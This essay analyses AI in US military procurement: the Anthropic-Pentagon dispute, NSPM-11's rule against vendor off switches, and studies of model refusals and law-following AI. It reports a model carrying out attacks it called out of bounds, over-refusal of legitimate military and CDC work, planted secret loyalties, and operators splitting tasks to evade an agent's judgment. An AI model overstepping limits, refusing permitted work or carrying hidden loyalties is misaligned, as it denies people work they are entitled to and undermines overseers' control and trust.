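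On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless it rehears the case, both rulings stand. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work, but Lin's order still protects Anthropic from the wider ban.

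The rest of the government has been less hostile. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April. In early September, Reuters' *Anthropic Back in Trump’s Favour, Says US Commerce Chief* (2026) reported signs that relations were improving.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but published contract language that barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Critics objected that the agreement's surveillance terms mostly restated existing law, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

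In early March, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their contract to ban intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses commercially purchased personal data. OpenAI also announced that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use its services without a further amendment.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement after the March changes |
|---|---|---|
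| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction where law or policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased data |
| How the company could enforce the limits | By contract only | By contract, by running the model in the cloud with its own safety filters, and through cleared staff |

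OpenAI's weapons clause is much weaker than Anthropic's, because Directive 3000.09 does not require human control of every weapon and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. But OpenAI kept technical means of enforcing its limits, which Anthropic did not have. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, for which he later apologised. Outsiders cannot judge that criticism without knowing what the filters block on classified work.

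### The rule against off switches

In June the White House responded to the wider problem with NSPM-11, which requires national security agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company is able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system the agencies' people depend on. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year.

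The rule covers what a company is able to do, even if it never does it. OpenAI's arrangement therefore seems to comply less well than Anthropic's, since a company that runs a model on its own servers can usually switch it off, while Anthropic could not access the copies it had delivered. The memorandum does not specify whether a refusal trained into a model counts. Such a refusal does prevent a use, but it is already present when the government tests and accepts the model, so nobody has changed the system without the government's knowledge.

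The most practical argument for the rule is that militaries need suppliers they can depend on. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, to Crimea for a naval drone attack on the Russian fleet. Whether or not he was right, Ukraine's commanders had to plan around one businessman's judgment. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) also blames the previous administration for leaving American forces dependent on single vendors.

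The other argument is democratic. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither chooses the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a vendor whose product is critical to a mission creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. The democratic argument is persuasive for battlefield decisions but less so for domestic surveillance, where the voters who are supposed to provide the control are the people affected and may never learn of it.

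The argument against the rule is that it removes one outside check. In the protest example, nobody on the list would know enough to sue, and a court or congressional committee might hear of it years later. The supplier might be the only outsider who could object beforehand, but if every contract requires "any lawful use", it has to accept every such use or give up the business. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum supports civil liberties in words only.

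A company's refusal is a weak check on a government that can turn to other suppliers. If five companies could each do a job, and each independently had a 50% chance of refusing an abusive request, the chance that at least one would agree is 97%. Refusals would restrain a government more reliably if every supplier's model had to decline the same clearly unlawful orders.

### How often models refuse military requests

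*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. One model flatly refused to answer 98.2% of the questions. The models also deflected between 0% and 21.3% of the questions, avoiding them without openly refusing.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026) found almost the opposite. Its questions concern military law, rules and doctrine, and the model that refused most often refused only nine of them (1.7%). The few refusals tended to be on high-consequence subjects, such as when troops may open fire or how they must treat detainees.

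The difference probably comes mainly from the questions. Safety training for civilian users makes models more likely to refuse questions about violence, terrorism and weapons technology, which soldiers must discuss routinely. A question about the rules for detainees sounds much safer. The 98.2% is also the worst result among 34 models, not a typical one. Both studies include models that are old by December 2026 standards.

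Neither result shows whether a model would refuse an unlawful order. A model that refuses to explain how a mine works does not protect civilians if it will help someone select them as targets. When the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025, the model refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Armed forces have good reason to want fewer refusals of that kind. A useful test would measure refusals of lawful requests separately from refusals of clearly unlawful ones, because a single refusal rate combines the two.

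### Why obedience can be dangerous

Soldiers' refusals have sometimes decided who governs a country, and they are most effective when many people join them. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power, but officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Two years earlier, Major General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his army against protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced and imprisoned him, and the army went in without him.

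Anyone who seizes power has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle, because a leader would need far fewer willing helpers if AI systems could do those people's work and obeyed whoever was in charge. They also warn of secret loyalties that a developer or intruder could plant in a system, and of small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful models.

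This danger depends on how much military work AI takes over. If a planning tool drafts orders for human troops, most of the old check remains because the troops can still refuse, but very little of it would remain with an army of autonomous drones. Copies of one model also tend to behave alike, whereas soldiers decide individually, so one training decision could make an entire drone force obedient or make it refuse by mistake. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy from several suppliers, partly to prevent a single hidden loyalty from spreading through the armed forces.

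Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But the document covers the company's general-access models, and some specialised models do not fully fit it. So an outsider cannot assume that a military version has been trained in the same way.

### Law-following AI

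In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws and to refuse instructions that would break them, whoever gives the instructions. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and willing to commit crimes for them. The law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights or treating them as persons. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for law-following agents is strongest in government, where officials' willingness to obey the law has restrained their superiors.

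The proposal answers part of the Pentagon's complaint, because legislatures and courts, rather than companies, would set the limits. It would not settle Anthropic's whole dispute, because Amodei objected to some surveillance that he believes is legal. A law-following agent would allow that surveillance until Congress changed the law.

Military law also suggests how certain the agent should be before it refuses. American soldiers must presume that an order is lawful unless it is plainly illegal, and the Pentagon's law of war manual gives an order to fire on shipwrecked people as an example of the exception. An agent following this standard would refuse to direct such an attack. The legality of the order to identify protesters is open to argument, so the agent would not refuse it outright, but it could send the order to a military lawyer and wait.

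### Can a model judge an order?

Models make legal mistakes. Average accuracy in *ARMOR 2025* ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%, so even the best models got about one question in 20 wrong. Mistaken refusals would also outnumber correct ones if unlawful orders are rare. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 orders, of which ten are clearly unlawful, and it refuses 90% of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones. It would make nine correct refusals and about 100 mistaken ones. If each refusal stops an operation, commanders will get rid of the agent. If refused orders go to a lawyer instead, 109 reviews may be worthwhile to catch nine unlawful orders. There is no time for legal review when a missile is seconds away, so defensive weapons probably need limits that people set in advance.

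A model may also know the law and still break it. Claude Mythos 5 similarly carried out attacks that, when asked, it called out of bounds. A legal exam won't show whether a model will obey the law, so testers would have to put it in realistic situations and see what it does.

A more serious objection is that the agent may know too little to judge an order. Whether a strike is proportionate, for example, depends on intelligence, other units' plans and the value of the target. A private soldier often knows no more than the agent would, which is one reason the law expects soldiers to refuse only plainly illegal orders. The agent would also miss most orders that are unlawful because of facts it does not have.

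Operators can exploit what the agent doesn't know. An officer could tell it that the protesters are foreign agents, or divide the work into steps that look harmless. The agent might be asked first to buy the location data, then to find the phones near the gate, and then to match those phones to addresses. If it sees each request separately, it may complete all three. A person or program would have to monitor the whole sequence, and should not report only to the officer. An enemy could also plant false evidence of civilians to make the agent refuse a lawful attack. Because the agent can be deceived, people with other sources of information should check its refusals quickly. The risk of deception is a poor reason to rule out refusals altogether, since an officer could misuse an agent that obeys every order without having to deceive it.

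The hardest case is an unlawful order from the top, because the executive branch's own lawyers may have declared it lawful. If the Pentagon decides what the model treats as law, its leaders can remove the refusals that would restrain them. If a company decides, the decision is open to the complaint that its executives are unelected. Congress could instead list in statute a few orders that every military AI system must refuse, such as firing on peaceful protesters or obstructing an election, and have testers outside the chain of command check each new model against the list. Such a law would be compatible with NSPM-11, which already requires adopted AI to comply with applicable law. It would still miss abuses nobody thought to list, and it would work only while the testers remained independent.
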